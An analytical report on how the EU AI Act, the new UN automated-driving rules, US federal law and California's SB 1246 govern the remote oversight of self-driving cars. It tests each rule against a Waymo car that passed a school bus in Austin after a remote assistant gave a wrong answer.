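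The requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, including human oversight, don't apply directly to self-driving software as part of a car. Article 2 excludes products covered by certain older safety laws from most of the Act. Those laws include the EU's type-approval rules for motor vehicles, under which an authority must approve a model before the manufacturer can sell it. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements "into account" when it writes certain new rules for vehicles. It could decide that a car needs a remote supervisor, or that a safe stop and good monitoring are enough.

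An AI system that controls a city's traffic lights may fall fully under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, and so need effective human oversight, because the Act separately lists safety components used to manage road traffic as high-risk. A self-driving taxi waiting at those lights would follow vehicle law instead. The split makes some sense, since type approval can test braking and fallback behaviour in much more detail than a general law on AI can. But Article 14 is not proof that European self-driving cars must have a human supervisor.

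### A global standard of careful driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. The forum passed the same rules under two international agreements, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries in a 1958 agreement adopted them unanimously, and a car approved in one of those countries can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada don't belong to that agreement. They were among 13 countries that voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement, which doesn't provide for mutual recognition of approvals. Officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027.

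The rules cover cars, buses and lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The version under the 1958 agreement has the provisional number 185. Manufacturers must submit their safety management to audits, monitor their vehicles in use and record safety data. They must also provide evidence that the system "poses no unreasonable risk".

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, calls this a "safety assurance" approach. An ordinary vehicle test might require a car to stop within a certain distance. Here the manufacturer also has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the whole system is safe enough. This suits learned planners, because no list of tests could cover every scene. But a safety case is harder for the authority to check than a stopping distance, because officials have to decide whether the manufacturer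 has left out an important danger.

Self-driving cars must be as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* shows that this standard was intended as a general concept. Each manufacturer would explain how it determined and applied the required level of safety, and no method would be considered better than the others.

In analysing its car's collision with a child in Santa Monica, Waymo compared the car with an imaginary driver who approached the school at the same speed. An authority that accepted this benchmark would be testing how quickly the car reacted, but not whether a careful driver would have approached more slowly. It should therefore examine how a manufacturer chose its imaginary driver as closely as it examines the results.

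The new rules don't cover driver-assistance systems, so they also do nothing for the driver who has to supervise a level 2 car.

### Federal law and the limits of a vote in Geneva

The American vote doesn't turn the UN rules into US law. Sidley explains that each country has to put them into effect through its own regulatory process. In its *Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA asked how its position on the draft might relate to "any future domestic actions" on the safety and performance of automated driving.

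US vehicle standards have traditionally covered equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. A car can meet all these standards without anyone testing its judgement at a junction. NHTSA can still investigate a dangerous defect and press for a recall, as it has with Waymo's school bus violations, but this usually happens after the cars are on the road. The SELF DRIVE Act, which members of the House of Representatives proposed in early 2026, would require a safety case for automated driving systems and so bring federal law closer to the UN approach.

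Remote workers don't fit neatly into the American division of powers, in which the federal government regulates vehicles and the states license drivers. A worker in Michigan who advises a car in Texas is neither part of the vehicle nor, in the usual sense, its driver. Senator Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote operations, but California has already passed its own law.

### What California will require from July 2028

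Police in California could once issue traffic citations only to a licensed person, so they could not ticket a driverless car. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) lets police send the manufacturer a notice of a moving violation, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. The notice goes to the company and not to a worker in its operations centre, which makes it harder for the company to shift the blame onto that worker.

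Governor Gavin Newsom signed a further law, Senate Bill 1246, on 30 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the final text, which takes effect on 1 July 2028. Its main provisions are:

- A remote driver, who steers, brakes or accelerates the car in real time, must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California for that class of vehicle.
- Companies must have enough staff and communications capacity for remote workers to respond immediately when a car or an official needs them. There is an exception for wider telecommunications failures outside the company's control.
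- When a crashed or stuck car blocks traffic or needs help on site, the company must immediately send a technician with the authority and ability to move it. The same applies when emergency officials ask for one.
- If a shared fault disables many cars and may create a hazard, the company must immediately tell the local authorities where the cars are.
- If a commercial car has no manual controls, remote staff must be able to put it in neutral, move it as officials direct, or switch it off.

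The licence and location rule doesn't cover remote assistants, whom the law defines as people who advise the car without driving it. In its findings, the legislature says that people "providing remote input" must be in the United States because of communication delays, but the operative section mentions only remote drivers. An earlier version would have required assistants to be in the country and hold a California licence, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly. The rule therefore doesn't stop Waymo from continuing to use assistants in the Philippines. Separate state regulations set training and permit standards for both remote drivers and remote assistants, as the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) notes.

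Lawmakers also removed a minimum staffing ratio. The bill first required one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles, and California Legislature's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* describes an amendment that changed this to one for every five. For the 3,000 vehicles Waymo had nationally in February, these ratios would have required 1,000 or 600 workers on duty instead of about 70. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the original ratio was unrelated to the number of requests for help. The objection is sound, because a ratio of one to three could leave hundreds of workers bored as they monitor cars that rarely need help, while a rule about response times lets a company with fewer requests employ fewer workers.

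The same thing happened to the deadline for technicians. Early versions first gave them 10 minutes to arrive, then 20 minutes in at least 90% of cases. The final law requires the Department of Motor Vehicles to adopt guidelines by July 2028 on reasonable response times, taking account of traffic, location and fleet size. This is more realistic for rural roads, but nobody will know how demanding the rule is until the department writes the guidelines.

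Cities and counties can sue for up to $5,000 each time a company breaks its duties to send technicians or notify the authorities. They can also seek up to $10,000 for each commercial car that interferes with emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) leads with this second penalty. If 100 taxis interfered for that long in a blackout, the company could owe $1 million, although a court may consider causes outside the company's control. Violations aren't crimes, and the fines don't apply to breaches of the licence rule for remote drivers or the duty to respond to calls.

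Companies will have to give the state quarterly records of technicians' response times, crashes, blocked roads and emergency requests. The state will publish summary figures for each manufacturer. This would improve on what is public now, but the required records don't include how often remote assistants answer questions or how often they are wrong, the figures Markey's staff couldn't get.

### Which rules would have helped in Austin?

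The worker's wrong answer of "No" about the school bus on 12 January 2026 is a useful test of these laws. The incident happened in Texas, so California's rules didn't apply, but we can still consider what effect each rule would have had.

California's licence rule would have made no difference, because the worker was an assistant and was already in the United States. Sending a technician would not have helped either, because the car had passed the bus long before anyone could have arrived. A duty to answer immediately might have made matters slightly worse, since the car was waiting safely and the worker needed to look at the bus for longer.

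Holding the company responsible for the violation is fairer than blaming the worker, and Texas law has done so since 2017 by treating the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic offences. Waymo therefore had a legal reason to avoid passing buses, but its cars still did. A larger penalty might have led Waymo to test its fix more thoroughly or check doubtful answers, though it couldn't have corrected a mistake the worker had already made.

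Germany's rule might have helped more, because the car would have had to propose a manoeuvre instead of asking only about the signals. "May I pass this school bus?" makes the consequence of a wrong answer much clearer. But the German procedure begins when the car detects that continuing would break a traffic rule, and this car had asked because it was uncertain. To help in Austin, the rule would also have to apply when the car detects only a possible violation.

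If Article 14 applied, it would require Waymo to make its workers aware of automation bias and give them the means to interpret what the car showed them. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, and in most cases requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A similar two-person check for school buses might have helped in Austin.

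The UN approach could have prevented the mistake earlier. School districts had already recorded many violations by December 2025, when Waymo filed its recall and said it had updated every car. An authority reviewing the company's safety case could have demanded proof that the update worked and asked what would happen if a remote worker misread the signals. This would work only if the authority treated a worker's error as a fault in the system. If the safety case simply listed human assistance as a safeguard, the authority would have missed the problem in its audit.

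A much simpler measure, and the one most certain to have prevented the violation, was to keep Waymo's cars off the roads while children were travelling to school. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to do this from 5:20 to 9:30 on school mornings, and the car passed the bus at about 7:55, but Waymo was free to refuse. California's emergency officials can order driverless cars to avoid an area, and companies must pass the order on to their fleets within two minutes, but that power is for sudden emergencies and wouldn't cover a daily school run. A state regulator with power over a company's permit could impose a restriction like the one Austin wanted, and lift it once the company had published how many loading buses its cars had met and how many they had passed.
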